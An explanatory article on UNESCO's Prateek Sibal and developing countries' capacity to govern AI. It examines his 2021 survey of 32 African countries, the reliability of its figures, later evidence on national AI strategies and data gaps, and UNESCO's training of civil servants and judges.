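# Prateek Sibal on Developing Countries' Capacity to Govern AI

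## Who is Prateek Sibal, and what does he mean by the capacity to govern AI?

Prateek Sibal is a programme specialist at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, and works on artificial intelligence and digital transformation at its Paris headquarters. He repeatedly argues in his writing and public talks that many developing countries cannot yet govern AI because they lack the staff, institutions, laws, data and computing power to do so. Governing AI in this sense includes much more than passing an AI law. A ministry governs AI when it decides whether to buy a system that ranks benefit claims, and a judge does so when she decides whether a defendant may see how a risk score was calculated.

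### His post, and the limits of UNESCO's powers

Sibal coordinates AI work for UNESCO's Communication and Information Sector. This work focuses on capacity building, which means training, advice and institutional support intended to help a country make and enforce decisions about AI. According to the Internet Governance Forum's speaker biography, *Prateek Sibal*, it covers the executive, the legislature and the judiciary. An undated RegHorizon profile, *Prateek Sibal*, states that his programmes have supported over 100 countries, but does not explain what the support consisted of or what came of it. Earlier, he worked for a member of parliament in India and founded a start-up to publish books in Indian tribal languages. He teaches digital government at Sciences Po in Paris and, according to a second RegHorizon profile, is a PhD scholar at the Hertie School in Berlin.

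He also sits on many international committees. He represents UNESCO at GlobalPolicy.AI, where eight intergovernmental organisations exchange views on AI policy, and he belongs to working groups at the World Bank and the African Union. He was an observer on the Council of Europe committee that worked on its AI convention. The page *Prateek Sibal* on the OECD's AI policy site lists him as an observer in expert groups on AI risk and accountability and on AI incidents. These roles are evidence that he takes part in the discussions, but not that the groups adopted his views.

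The African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024), which its Executive Council adopted in Accra in July 2024, lists "Sibal Prateek" among five UNESCO contributors in its acknowledgements. The acknowledgements don't link him to any particular passage, so the strategy counts as the African Union's position rather than his. Two months before the adoption, the African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) had credited UNESCO with both financial and technical support. The strategy proposes a programme for 2025 to 2030, which the OECD's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) summarises as ranging from building capabilities to attracting investment.

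UNESCO can advise governments, train their staff and set standards, but it cannot regulate, so it cannot fine a company or order a ministry to switch off a system. Its main AI standard is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Member states adopted it unanimously in 2021, according to Noovo Info's *L’UNESCO peut être un «modérateur» dans le «débat global» sur l’IA* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report. UNESCO recommendations are not binding, unlike the Council of Europe's convention, which binds the states that ratify it. UNESCO's later guidelines on AI in courts are not binding either. CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* presents them as practical guidance for judges and judicial institutions.

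Outsiders cannot easily tell how far governments act on such standards. Tawfik Jelassi, the assistant director-general for Sibal's sector, told a conference in May 2024 that more than 50 countries were implementing the Recommendation, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Leading in the Digital Era* (2024). UNESCO's director-general, Khaled el-Enany, spoke in September 2026 of work with more than 80 governments. Both counts are UNESCO's own, and neither man detailed any country's progress. The United States, home to several of the leading AI companies, was not a UNESCO member when the Recommendation passed. It rejoined in 2023 and will leave again on 31 December 2026.

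Enforcement therefore stays with national governments and courts, which is why their capacity matters so much to Sibal's argument. If a ministry has nobody to apply a UNESCO standard, the standard has no effect there.

### Telling his views from UNESCO's

Sibal writes with colleagues and often for an institution, so his own views must be separated carefully from UNESCO's decisions. *Artificial Intelligence Needs Assessment Survey in Africa* (Sibal and Neupane, 2021) is the main text, and it sets out what 32 African countries said they lacked for AI. UNESCO published the report with a disclaimer at the front that its ideas and opinions are those of the authors, Sibal and Bhanu Neupane, and "do not commit the Organization".

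Sibal's contribution is less clear in a later article, *Pioneers of digital governance in Africa* (2024), which he published with his UNESCO colleague Seet Ynn Tan. It recommends a list of skills that civil servants need for AI and digital transformation, but four other authors wrote that list for a working group that UNESCO and the telecoms company Nokia co-chaired. The group belonged to the Broadband Commission, a UN-backed body on internet access, and drew on interviews with policymakers and consultations with experts, according to the Commission's *What competencies do public sector officials need to enhance national digital transformations?* However, a background paper with a closely matching abstract carries only the name of Sibal's section at UNESCO. It seems fair to say that Sibal endorses the framework and helped to spread it.

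Both the draft and final court guidelines are institutional documents. UNESCO (2024) released the draft for consultation in its own name, and IFACCA's *Guidelines for the use of AI systems in courts and tribunals* (2025) dates the final version to 3 December 2025. Sibal speaks most directly in interviews and panels, though the Digital Watch transcripts of his 2024 sessions are machine-generated and carry a warning that they may contain errors.

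### What counts as governing AI

Sibal and Neupane define AI governance as the shared principles, rules, decision procedures and programmes by which governments, companies and civil society, "in their respective roles", shape how AI develops and how people use it. They say they took inspiration from debates on internet governance, which a UN working group defined in nearly the same words in 2005.

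Under this broad definition, a company that sets rules for its own chatbot is governing AI, and so is a consumer group that helps draft a technical standard. Organizations outside the state can therefore lack capacity too. Sibal and Neupane repeat UNESCO's lesson from internet governance that civil society groups often cannot afford to take part fully, and that decisions then tend to neglect human rights. The definition doesn't settle who prevails when a ministry, a vendor and the public disagree, because it refers to their "respective roles" without assigning them.

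Sibal also uses "AI" to mean more than large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In *Can AI be beneficial to justice systems in countries in conflict?* (2026), a podcast interview from DCAF, the Geneva Centre for Security Sector Governance, he remarked that people now tend to equate the two, while courts also have rule-based tools for jobs such as document search. He said a tool built for legal research is the wrong one for writing summaries. Part of the capacity to govern AI is being able to tell such tools apart before buying them.

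### The argument, step by step

Sibal and Neupane start with legal questions that existing legislation does not adequately answer and on which courts often have no precedent: who is liable when an AI system makes a decision, who owns what it generates, and when personalising the content people see online begins to restrict their access to information. They also see an ethical difficulty in the way AI blurs the line between persons and objects, because this unsettles ordinary ideas of who is responsible for an act.

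Sibal has since qualified this. At a May 2024 session on the judiciary, transcribed in Digital Watch's *The Future of AI in the Judiciary* (2024), he observed that most countries have no laws that govern AI directly, but said that judges can already use international human rights law against bias and discrimination. This narrows the claim but doesn't refute it, because human rights law helps a judge a good deal when an algorithm discriminates, but much less when the dispute is over who owns a machine-written text. Relying on human rights law also makes judges' understanding of AI more important, because only a judge who understands what the system did can apply the older law to it.

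Sibal and Neupane argue that countries need policy frameworks and also the staff and institutions to develop and implement them. Eight of the 32 countries in their survey reported having legal frameworks for AI, which put them ahead of most of the others on paper, but also significant shortages of people to handle the legal questions. Five years later, Sibal made the same complaint about courts, telling DCAF that he saw "a lot of pilots everywhere without any form of governance". He said judges often treat AI as a matter for the IT team, although it raises questions of impartiality and non-discrimination that an IT team can't settle for them.

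Sibal also claims that many developing countries lack these people and institutions. He and Tan write that shortages of digital skills are especially marked in lower-middle-income countries, which have less money to spend on them. Shortages are not limited to poor countries. At the public-sector session that Digital Watch transcribed, Jelassi cited a World Bank finding that 46% of the world's countries have no programme to improve digital skills in the public sector, and Slovenia's minister for digital transformation, Emilija Stojmenova Duh, said that her country was short of experts too. But Slovenia has an academy for public servants and pays for much of their training. This suggests a more careful version of Sibal's claim, which is that most governments have a shortage but poorer ones have fewer resources to address it.

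Finally, Sibal and Neupane want outside support to follow the needs that countries state, and they present their survey as groundwork for that. They repeat a criticism from the UN Secretary-General's roadmap on digital cooperation, that digital capacity building "has been supply-driven as opposed to needs-based", meaning that donors offer the courses and advisers they happen to have. They propose help desks in each country to give advice suited to local conditions, and "triangular" cooperation, in which a beneficiary country works with a facilitator and a third, "pivot" country, so that African states can learn from one another as well as from donors.

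This step is the easiest to agree with but perhaps the least secure. A government with few people who understand AI may also struggle to say what it needs, and ministries do not always ask for what the public would. Stated needs are still a better starting point than a list of what a donor offers, but somebody has to check them against the problems officials and courts actually face.

### Three kinds of capacity

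Sibal uses "capacity" to mean the people, institutions, laws, money and technical resources that a country needs to make and enforce decisions about AI. Separating three parts of capacity is useful because weaknesses in each need a different solution.

Institutional capacity means having bodies with the authority and staff to make decisions and follow them up. Egypt's National Artificial Intelligence Council, which Sibal and Neupane describe, is a clear example. The communications minister leads the council, ministries from defence to higher education have seats on it, and it supervises how the national AI strategy is carried out.

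Technical capacity covers data, computing power, and the skill to run and check a system. Sibal told DCAF that courts in many places still keep their records on paper. Such a court cannot test a search tool on its own past cases, even if its rules are good.

Legal capacity means having laws that give people rights and officials powers. If a country's law forbids discrimination by algorithm, a person whom a lending system rejects because of her ethnicity has grounds for a claim. Without such a law, or an older one that a judge can interpret to cover her case, she may have none.

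Funding one of these does not provide the others. A donor can pay for servers in a year or two, but a regulator needs a budget that outlasts the project, and only a parliament can pass a law. Training, the remedy closest to Sibal's own job, reaches the people in all three but does not provide servers or laws.

### The risks he has in view

Sibal thinks AI can be useful in public service. He told DCAF about a Colombian judge who had to rule on reparations after the civil war, a subject outside his expertise, and used generative AI to learn about it faster than he otherwise could have. The dangers Sibal describes come mostly from using such tools carelessly.

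Sibal explains bias most fully, using the example of predictive policing, in which software uses past records to forecast where crime will occur. Police record more crime where they patrol more, so the software predicts more crime in the same district, and the pattern repeats. He also warns of exclusion, which occurs when developers don't consider the population on which a tool will be used. Sibal and Neupane give the example of African languages. Researchers have built few of the datasets that language software needs for these languages, so their speakers are at a disadvantage when using it.

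Sibal worries about opacity because people cannot challenge an automated decision if they do not know a machine was involved. He also worries about judicial independence when vendors offer courts free tools, since the company may then control the data and the algorithm a judge relies on. Catastrophic risk from advanced AI does not come up in the DCAF interview or in his article with Tan.

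## What gaps did his survey find, and how far can its figures be trusted?

The survey that Sibal and Neupane published in 2021 is the main evidence behind Sibal's argument, and it describes Africa in 2020. They planned to run it online for a month from 5 March 2020, in English and French, but extended it to 30 June because of the pandemic. Its 34 questions covered national priorities, staff, institutions and laws. UNESCO sent it to its National Commissions, the bodies that link each member state to the organisation, and asked for answers from the authorities that handle AI. Only 48 of the 121 responses were complete, and these covered 32 countries. ChatGPT came out more than two years after the survey closed, so the figures are a baseline from before most governments had to deal with generative AI.

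### What the countries reported

Twenty-two countries said they had laws protecting personal data, but only nine had legal protection against algorithmic discrimination. A data protection law may stop a bank from collecting a customer's records without permission, but it may do little for her if the bank collected them lawfully and its scoring model gives everyone from her district a lower score. Sibal and Neupane warn that the 22 laws may need updating for uses like this, and acknowledge that they did not assess whether the laws were adequate.

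Nineteen of the 32 countries had neither legal frameworks for AI nor enough staff to handle the legal questions it raises, and only two said they had both. Twenty-six were short of people who could deal with its ethical questions. Twenty-three lacked both money and staff for industry standards, the technical rules for building and testing AI products, and no country had enough of both. Five governments had taken steps to train their officials about AI, as had one legislature and two judiciaries, but most countries wanted UNESCO's help with such training.

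Respondents also sorted 13 topics by importance and urgency. Twenty-two countries placed the use of AI for economic growth in the top category, while only seven placed measures against biased decisions there, the fewest for any topic. Sibal thinks outside support should follow the needs countries state, but that would give low priority to bias, the risk he explains most fully.

### Missing data, and why it weakens regulators

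An AI system learns from a training dataset, a large collection of examples such as recorded speech with matching transcripts. Sixteen countries told Sibal and Neupane that they had no such datasets and too few people to make them. Another nine had datasets but too few people to develop more, and the other seven had the people but no datasets.

Ten of the 16 countries with neither also reported initiatives to publish government data openly. The two answers are compatible, because a ministry can put budget tables and lists of schools online without producing anything that would help a machine to recognise speech. An open data portal therefore doesn't close the gap by itself. Sibal and Neupane recommend public repositories and common formats, so that researchers can combine datasets, and privacy safeguards for the data governments release.

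Many African languages lack datasets. Sibal and Neupane cite a count of 2,144 African languages, about 30% of the world's living languages. In 2026, African languages are still significantly underrepresented in the training data of most commercial AI systems, according to the OECD's *AI governance in Africa*. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* also finds that a few languages dominate this data.

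Some of the response has come from within Africa. Masakhane, a researchers' network started in 2018, has built open benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) for more than 100 African languages, which is a large achievement but still covers only about one in twenty. Nigeria, one of the 16 countries with neither datasets nor people in 2020, is developing a model called Atlas for its three major languages and Nigerian-accented English. Egypt already uses its national Arabic model, Karnak, to process government documents.

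Sibal and Neupane discuss the lack of data mostly as a problem for developers, since without data new firms struggle to challenge established ones and universities struggle to do research. The effect on regulators deserves as much attention. Suppose a regulator suspects that a lender's software rejects speakers of one language more often than other applicants. To check, she needs records of who applied, what language they speak and what the software decided, and someone to analyse them. If the lender uses a chatbot, she also needs test questions in that language and computers to run them on. Without these, she has to accept the lender's own account.

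Cai and Guan (2026) similarly argue in *The Differentiated Global South* that a country's ability to regulate AI, as well as to build it, depends on data centres, cloud services, chips, electricity and networks. Free models help only in part, because developers often publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, but keep the training data secret. A government can then run and adapt the model but cannot independently audit it. Running it also takes specialised processors and a technical team.

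This argument is stronger for some kinds of oversight than others. Checking a lender's past decisions for unequal treatment requires good records and an ordinary computer, while testing a large language model requires much more computing power. In many of the cases Sibal worries about, regulators will probably be limited by a lack of usable records before they are limited by computing power.

### Checking the survey against itself

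The survey's weakest point is its respondents. For 25 of the 32 countries, the figures rest on a single response. Communications ministries replied for several countries, but the finance ministry answered for Cabo Verde and a university journalism department answered for Eswatini. The report's table of respondents adds up to 46 responses, although the text gives 48.

Who answered the survey matters most for the smallest numbers. The only positive answer on training legislators came from Equatorial Guinea's Ministry for Culture, Tourism and Arts Promotion, which also gave one of the two positive answers on training judges. The other came from INES-Ruhengeri, a university in Rwanda. Both respondents may have been right, but neither was well placed to know, and Sibal and Neupane give no details of the training in either country. A respondent elsewhere who had never heard of a course for judges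 would have answered no, so the real figures could be lower or higher.

Self-assessment is also a poor way to rank countries. Egypt, which had a national AI council, reported a shortage of people to work on ethical questions, while Equatorial Guinea's culture ministry reported no such shortage. Officials who work on a subject may be more aware of what their country lacks.

The count of national strategies has a more serious problem. Sibal and Neupane list 13 countries as having launched AI strategies, including Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe, but a few pages later they write that work on strategy and policy in those three was still "underway". The OECD has since compiled a list of national strategies with their dates, and it does not support most of the 13 entries.

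| Countries the survey counted as having launched an AI strategy | Status in the OECD's list, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Egypt | 2020, with an update in 2025 |
| Ghana, Senegal | 2023 |
| Zimbabwe | Two entries, 2023 and 2026 |
| Zambia | 2024 |
| Uganda | Still under development |
| Cameroon, Congo, Eswatini, Gambia, Madagascar, Sao Tome and Principe, Sierra Leone | Not on the list |

According to the OECD's dates, Egypt was the only one of these 13 countries with a national AI strategy in 2020. In *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025*, Onunwa and Shehu (2025) list two of the missing countries, Eswatini and Sierra Leone, among those that had released no AI policy or roadmap by October 2025. Yet the survey counts both as having a strategy and a policy. Some respondents probably counted drafts or general digital plans. For example, Congo's entry in the survey report refers to *Vision Congo Digital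 2025*, a general digital development plan.

The OECD's list isn't entirely precise either, because governments announce the same strategy several times. The list dates Ghana's strategy to 2023, but CADE's *Ghana launches UNESCO AI readiness assessment to guide ethical AI policy* describes it as "forthcoming". In Zimbabwe, Bulawayo24 reported that the cabinet approved the 2026–2030 strategy in October 2025 and scheduled its launch for March 2026.

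Other totals in the survey are less precise than they appear. Sibal and Neupane write that 28 countries had taken, or were considering, measures to organise their governments' work on AI, but in 14 of these the government had not begun discussions. The survey counts Cameroon both as a country with legislation on some of AI's challenges and as one of the 19 without legal frameworks for them, which makes sense only if its legislation is very narrow.

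The authors acknowledge that their respondents, who came from different ministries and institutions, did not all know enough to answer every question with authority. They also note that many African countries did not reply, so the survey gives an incomplete picture of the continent, and they present totals instead of comparing states. Kenya, South Africa, Morocco, Ethiopia and Mauritius are all absent. Mauritius had published an AI strategy in 2018, before any country in the sample.

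Respondents also had a reason to stress their shortages, because the same questionnaire asked what support countries wanted from UNESCO, and all 32 asked for help in building capacity. But most of the errors that outsiders can check overstate what governments had already done, so correcting them would make the countries look less prepared. The broad pattern is therefore believable. A result of 26 out of 32 would still be a majority if quite a few answers were wrong, but the difference between one legislature and two judiciaries means almost nothing.

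### What later evidence adds

UNESCO continued to use the survey, and its background paper for the Internet Governance Forum also drew on the 32 countries to describe governments' needs. Policy has changed considerably since then. The OECD listed 17 African countries with a national AI strategy as of April 2026, though most countries on the continent still had none.

Later in the year, some countries moved forward on AI governance while South Africa moved back. Rwanda approved its first institution devoted entirely to AI (Whitehead, 2026, *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency*). In November, Zimbabwe's cabinet approved a set of ethical principles to guide its AI strategy (Whitehead, 2026, *Zimbabwe’s Cabinet Approves National AI Charter*). Gabon's officials reviewed a draft of their national strategy (Whitehead, 2026, *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030*). South Africa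 withdrew its AI policy in April, so it does not appear on the World Bank's map of countries with strategies (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africa Left Off World Bank's Global AI Strategy Map*).

A strategy commits a government to little unless it is funded and enforced. Onunwa and Shehu scored 20 African countries on 12 criteria, including budgets, laws and monitoring, and found that only a fraction had backed their plans with any of these three. Promised funding varies widely. Kenya committed about $1.1 billion up to 2030, mainly for infrastructure, while Ethiopia gave its AI institute about $7.7 million in its 2025 budget. The scores seem generous, since Egypt tied for first with 20 of 24 points despite having no binding AI law and no clear budget for its strategy.

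Onunwa and Shehu also count 35 African countries with data protection laws. The survey found 22, but it covered only 32 countries, so the difference doesn't mean that 13 more countries have passed laws. The share is about two-thirds in both cases. The two also find that few African countries have regulators with the technical capacity to audit an algorithm, which matters more for Sibal's argument.

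The OECD reached much the same conclusion from a workshop it helped to run in Nairobi in March 2026 for officials and experts from 12 countries. It found that most African countries already have data protection authorities, telecoms regulators or other bodies with a relevant mandate, but that these bodies have limited ability to assess the risks particular to AI. Participants also described pilot projects that ran out of money for maintenance and skilled staff who left for jobs abroad. Much of this evidence again comes from officials describing their own governments, but it agrees with the survey six years later and identifies the weakness more precisely.

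The survey has no figures on computing power, but later sources do. Cai and Guan put the number of data centres in all of Africa at about 260, less than 6% of the United States total. That comparison overstates Africa's capacity, because many of its centres are small. Anjali Kaur, writing in CSIS's *From Divide to Delivery*, says Africa has less than 1% of the world's data centre capacity and 18% of the world's population. Even internet access is scarce in the poorest countries. Danish (2026), in *AI and the Global South*, cites figures from the UN's telecoms agency showing that 23% of people in low-income countries use the internet, compared with 94% in high-income ones.

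Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, is less worried about computing power in poorer countries. In the Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), he argues that they "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit from AI, because small, cheap tools can already improve health care, schooling and courts. This is a good reason not to spend scarce money on copying Silicon Valley, but it is less relevant to oversight, because a ministry that buys a small tool still needs someone to check whether it works. The World Bank identifies data quality and availability as the most common barriers to using AI in government, and warns that rules don't protect people in practice without the capacity to enforce them.

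### UNESCO's country assessments

Most countries in the 2020 survey had one respondent. In December 2022, UNESCO launched a more thorough way to study a country than sending it a questionnaire. Its Readiness Assessment Methodology examines how prepared a country is to apply the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. For India's assessment, UNESCO and the government consulted more than 600 people from government, universities, industry and civil society over 18 months, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment*.

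Several African governments have used the method. Benamara (2025) covered Egypt's results in *Egypt, UNESCO and EU Unveil Landmark AI Readiness Assessment Report*. ITWeb Africa reported in *Malawi moves to strengthen AI ecosystem* that Malawi brought officials, academics and donors together in Lilongwe to review its draft before adopting it. A similar review might have caught the survey's errors about strategies. But it doesn't make an assessment independent, because the government under study helps to produce the report and has an interest in how it reads. Policy also doesn't always follow quickly from a finished assessment. The International Science Council (2026) noted that Namibia had completed one and still had no national AI strategy.

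Other UN bodies are also collecting evidence. The UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 national assessments from 2024 to 2026. The countries are not a representative sample, because assessments took place only where governments asked for one and it suited the agency's plans. The UN Economic Commission for Africa intends to publish an African AI readiness index in the first half of 2027 and update it every year, according to PARIS21, a partnership that supports national statistics. Unlike a single survey, an annual index could show whether the shortages of 2020 are shrinking.

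### Does "Global South" hide too much?

Some researchers object to discussing developing countries' capacity as one problem. Kaur writes in the CSIS article that treating the Global South as a single category "obscures more than it reveals". She points out that India generates roughly a fifth of the world's data but has only about 3% of global data centre capacity, while China has built up its own chips and cloud platforms.

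Cai and Guan develop the objection furthest. They sort countries into four types by what they are able to do and what they want from AI policy. Most African Union members put development first. South-East Asian states try to balance the rules of larger powers through flexible regional guidelines. India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates seek more control over their own technology and rules. Small island states in the Pacific and Caribbean rely heavily on templates from UNESCO or regional organisations. A training course or model law from abroad could therefore have much more influence on policy in Fiji than in Brazil.

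Their typology has the same fault on a smaller scale, since it groups most of Africa together even though Rwanda is setting up an AI agency and Namibia has no AI strategy. Sibal and Neupane observed in 2021 that countries also wanted different things from AI. Those with security problems wanted it to help build peace, those dependent on tourism or farming wanted tools for those industries, and fisheries mattered to small island states.

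Cai and Guan nevertheless keep the term "Global South", because most of these countries have little control over AI's supply chains or its international rules. The term suits discussions of global negotiations for that reason, but it is a weak basis for deciding what a particular government lacks. Sibal's survey covers only Africa, and its results may not carry over to other regions. India has about 16% of the world's AI talent, according to the assessment that CADE summarised, and the gaps identified there include weak legal frameworks and poor coordination between national and regional authorities.

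## Why train officials and judges, and does the training work?

Of the 32 countries in Sibal and Neupane's survey, 25 asked UNESCO for training for government officials, 29 for members of parliament and 29 for the judiciary. UNESCO was asking what help it could give, so these numbers don't show that training is what the countries lack most. Court staff elsewhere want training too. *Use of AI tools in the Colombian Judiciary* (Gutiérrez and Peralta, 2025) cites a 2024 survey by Brazil's National Council of Justice in which more than 95% of respondents thought it appropriate to receive workplace training in generative AI.

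### What an official should be able to do

For civil servants, UNESCO relies on the competency framework that Sibal and Tan helped to spread. The Broadband Commission launched the framework in September 2022. It lists 14 competencies, in three domains, that public officials need to improve their country's digital transformation. According to UNESCO's *Are civil servants ready for digital transformation?*, officials need not become technical experts, but they should follow new technology and understand its effects on society.

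Digital planning and design comes before anyone buys or builds anything. An official should be able to define a problem, see what else it is connected to, and judge whether a digital tool would help. UNESCO's *Torchbearers of Digital Governance in Africa* adds that she should know what current AI tools can do and be able to draft an AI strategy that suits her country.

Under data use and governance, an official should be able to manage data and base decisions on it, protect privacy, and tell whether a project complies with human rights law. Under digital management and execution, which covers running the project, she should be able to work out which skills the project needs, involve the people who will use the system, and improve it in stages.

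Suppose a welfare ministry wants to buy software that ranks benefit claims by their risk of fraud. The official in charge first asks why the ministry pays wrong claims. If most errors come from a confusing form, a better form will reduce them more than the software will. Next she asks which past cases the vendor used to build the ranking, since uneven inspections can bias it just as uneven patrols bias predictive policing. She also checks whether the law allows the ministry to use the records this way. If she goes ahead, she starts with a small trial where caseworkers review claims without seeing the ranking, then compares their findings with it.

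The framework is useful for identifying these questions but less useful for the purchase itself. Procurement is not one of the 14 competencies, although an official has the most influence over a vendor before signing the contract. Some of the skills, such as "thinking laterally" or creating an "empowering culture", are also hard to teach or test.

Sibal heard similar criticism at the Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto in October 2023, where he moderated a session on the framework with GIZ, the German development agency. Miriam Stankovich, a digital policy specialist who trains civil servants in several regions, said officials find words such as ethics and transparency wonderful and then ask what they mean in practice. She wanted the framework to add a phase for monitoring, evaluation and learning. Her remarks come from the live captions in IGF's *Empowering Civil Servants for Digital Transformation*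 (2023), which may contain errors, but the main points are clear.

Sibal himself spoke mostly about how to put the framework to use. He said UNESCO could not do this alone, and that the many training projects he had heard about that week "don't seem to be talking to each other". He proposed a coalition to share experience, write free training materials and supply experts to governments. According to the IGF session page, UNESCO had already launched this coalition in March, but in October he was still asking participants what it should do.

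He also agreed with a Brazilian statistician that measuring digital skills is extremely important, but said that no global measure exists and that the available substitutes mostly measure education. This is a serious gap in his case for training, because without such a measure nobody can tell how large the shortage is or whether a course has reduced it. Gianluca Misuraca, who directs a master's programme on AI in public services, told the session that he was developing a self-assessment method with UNESCO. Self-assessment would help a ministry choose courses, but it is no more reliable for comparing countries than it was in the 2020 survey.

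### Two things judges need to learn

A judge who never uses AI may still have to rule on a dispute about it. If the welfare ministry stops a woman's benefits because AI software flagged her, and she sues, the judge must decide what the ministry has to disclose and whether a caseworker really made the decision. AI also affects ordinary evidence. Jon Truby, a technology law researcher, told judges at a training in Bangkok that courts will increasingly have to verify recordings, financial statements and health records because generative AI makes them easier to fake. UNDP's *Strengthening Judicial Capacity on the Ethical and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that he warned this will add to the work of courts already short of resources.

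The other need for training arises when courts use AI themselves. Sibal told DCAF that they do so largely to clear backlogs. He said India had about 50 million pending cases and Brazil, he thought, 80 to 90 million, but gave no source for either number. Large backlogs explain why courts want faster tools, but they don't show whether the tools reduce them. He also said that research had found time savings of 15 to 20% in searching documents, but didn't name the research.

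Brazil's Supreme Court admits an appeal only if it meets a condition called "general repercussion", and the court's Victor system helps staff find the appeals that meet it. Sibal said Brazil had cut the time it takes to process these cases, but he wrongly described them as cases the court must hear urgently. He also said that a tool in India called SUVAS translates rulings into about 16 regional languages. UNESCO's *Draft Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2024) put the number at ten. Both could be right, since the tool may have gained languages in the two years between.

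Sibal described a Colombian judge who used generative AI to learn reparations law. A judge new to a subject gains the most from a quick explanation but is also the least likely to notice errors in it. UNESCO's draft lists cases in the United States, South Africa and Brazil in which judges or lawyers relied on rulings that a chatbot had invented. Sibal did not say how the Colombian judge checked what he had learned. This second-hand account of one judge shows that judges find these tools useful, but not that the tools improve their rulings.

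### How many judges have had any guidance?

UNESCO surveyed judicial operators, its term for judges, prosecutors, lawyers and court staff, about how they use AI. According to Gutiérrez and Peralta, 563 people from 96 countries replied in late 2023. According to UNESCO's timetable, the survey ran from September 2023 to April 2024. UNESCO published the results in May 2024.

In the survey, 44% had used AI tools for work. Half of these had done so only once or about once a month, so regular users made up less than a quarter of the sample. UNESCO also reported that 93% were familiar with AI, but Sabra's breakdown in *AI in Global Majority Judicial Systems* shows that this includes 20% with only slight familiarity, along with 41% with moderate knowledge and 31% who considered themselves highly knowledgeable.

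Writers often cite a third figure, 9%, as proof that judges need training, but they don't agree on what it measures. In UNESCO's draft guidelines, it is the share of respondents who said their organisations had issued guidelines or provided AI-related training. A later UNESCO release changed this to the share who had received training or had access to guidelines, and UNDP similarly describes it as the share who had received institutional training or guidance. DCAF's *Artificial intelligence and access to justice in fragile and conflict-affected situations* (2026) mentions only guidelines. It also changes the 44% from people who had used AI tools to people "actively using ChatGPT".

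The draft's wording is the most precise, and it describes the training that courts and other employers had offered. A judge who had taken a UNESCO course online could still have answered no if her own court had offered nothing. The 9% therefore doesn't measure how many judges have had training.

The sample has limits too. UNESCO sent the survey to its own network and received 563 replies from 96 countries, an average of about six per country. People who already follow UNESCO's work are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues, so judges in general may have used it less than the respondents did. The evidence from Colombia is better. *Usos, percepciones y gobernanza de los sistemas de inteligencia artificial*, by Gutiérrez and Peralta, reports that 91% of the judicial staff surveyed had received no formal training in AI and 93% thought such training necessary.

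### The courses

In 2022, UNESCO began offering judicial operators an online course on AI and the rule of law. It developed the six-module introduction with The Future Society, a policy non-profit, and promised it in seven languages, including Arabic, Russian and Chinese (*MOOC on Artificial Intelligence the Rule of Law*, 2022). UNESCO later published a manual, the *Global Toolkit on AI and the Rule of Law*, for judges, prosecutors and public lawyers, and for the law schools and judicial institutes that train them.

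Sibal and his colleagues also teach in person. He told the Kyoto session that he had been in Gambia earlier in 2023 to train about 50 magistrates. In 2025, UNESCO and UNDP brought 27 judges from 13 Asia-Pacific countries to Bangkok for three days. The judges discussed real uses of AI in courts, along with bias, transparency and the risk of widening inequalities.

The newest course is a free online course with the University of Oxford. Sibal described it to DCAF as "coming up" in an interview published in June 2026, but it had opened on 27 April. Oxford Faculty of Law's *Faculty of Law co-creates new online course on AI* says the course, which doesn't teach coding, concentrates on decisions judges have to make, such as whether to admit AI-generated evidence and how far to rely on a decision-support tool. Participants work through cases on risk assessment systems and drafting tools, and learn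 what safeguards to ask for before relying on either.

Oxford says the course takes about 18 hours. UNESCO's announcement, reprinted in SUFE's *UNESCO and University of Oxford launch a free global course on AI* (2026), lists about 12 hours plus optional reading. The course opened in English, with French and Spanish to follow in June. That is fewer languages than the 2022 course offered, a drawback for a course meant to reach courts worldwide.

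### What has anyone measured?

Most published results count people. The UNESCO initiative behind the court guidelines has trained over 36,000 judicial operators in 160 countries, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals*, but that total doesn't show how many studied AI. Exeter College, Oxford's *Exeter College Fellow helps launch global AI training programme for judges* (2026) describes the Oxford course as open to up to 100,000 judges and judicial professionals in 100 countries. That figure is the number of places on offer, not the number of people who enrol or finish. UNDP's account of the Bangkok training describes what the judges discussed, but reports no test of what they learned and no follow-up in their courts.

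The best evaluation is of a Colombian course that UNESCO did not run. In the first half of 2024, the Universidad de los Andes and the council that governs Colombia's judiciary gave 1,400 volunteers 50 hours of training, including 35 hours of live online classes. Some of the volunteers were judges and magistrates, but most were other court staff. Gutiérrez and Peralta, who work at the university, questioned them at the beginning and end of the course.

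| What court staff reported | Start of course (1,391 replies) | End of course (824 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or better knowledge of AI | 37% | 85% |
| Used generative AI for work | 26% | 44% |
| Used AI tools daily | 5% | 17% |
| Used a chatbot's answer without checking or correcting it | 4% | 1% |

These apparently large gains may be overstated, because two-fifths of the people who answered the first questionnaire did not answer the second, and the researchers could not match the two sets of replies. About 360 people reported using generative AI at work each time, which was 26% of the first group and 44% of the second. If the people who skipped the second questionnaire were mostly non-users, the number of users might not have risen at all.

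However, missing replies cannot explain everything. The number of daily users doubled from about 70 to 140, and the number reporting at least moderate knowledge rose from roughly 515 to 700, even though far fewer people replied. It also seems that not everyone in Colombia's courts was taking up AI at the time. When the judicial council surveyed staff across the country that July, only 29% of the 3,152 who replied had used an AI tool to make their work easier or faster. The comparison is rough because the council worded its question differently and reached different people, but it suggests that the course had some effect.

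It is less certain what kind of effect the training had. The answers are all self-reported, and someone who has just spent 50 hours learning to check a chatbot's output knows which answers are expected. Nobody compared the participants' rulings or drafts before and after the course. More frequent use isn't necessarily an improvement, since a judge who uses a chatbot every day has more chances to repeat its mistakes.

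The Colombian study suggests that a long course can make court staff more familiar with AI and probably more willing to use it. It doesn't show that they make better decisions, and it is weak evidence about UNESCO's courses, which are much shorter. A fairer test would compare how many planted errors judges catch in AI-written summaries before training, just afterwards and a year later.

### How fast does the training date?

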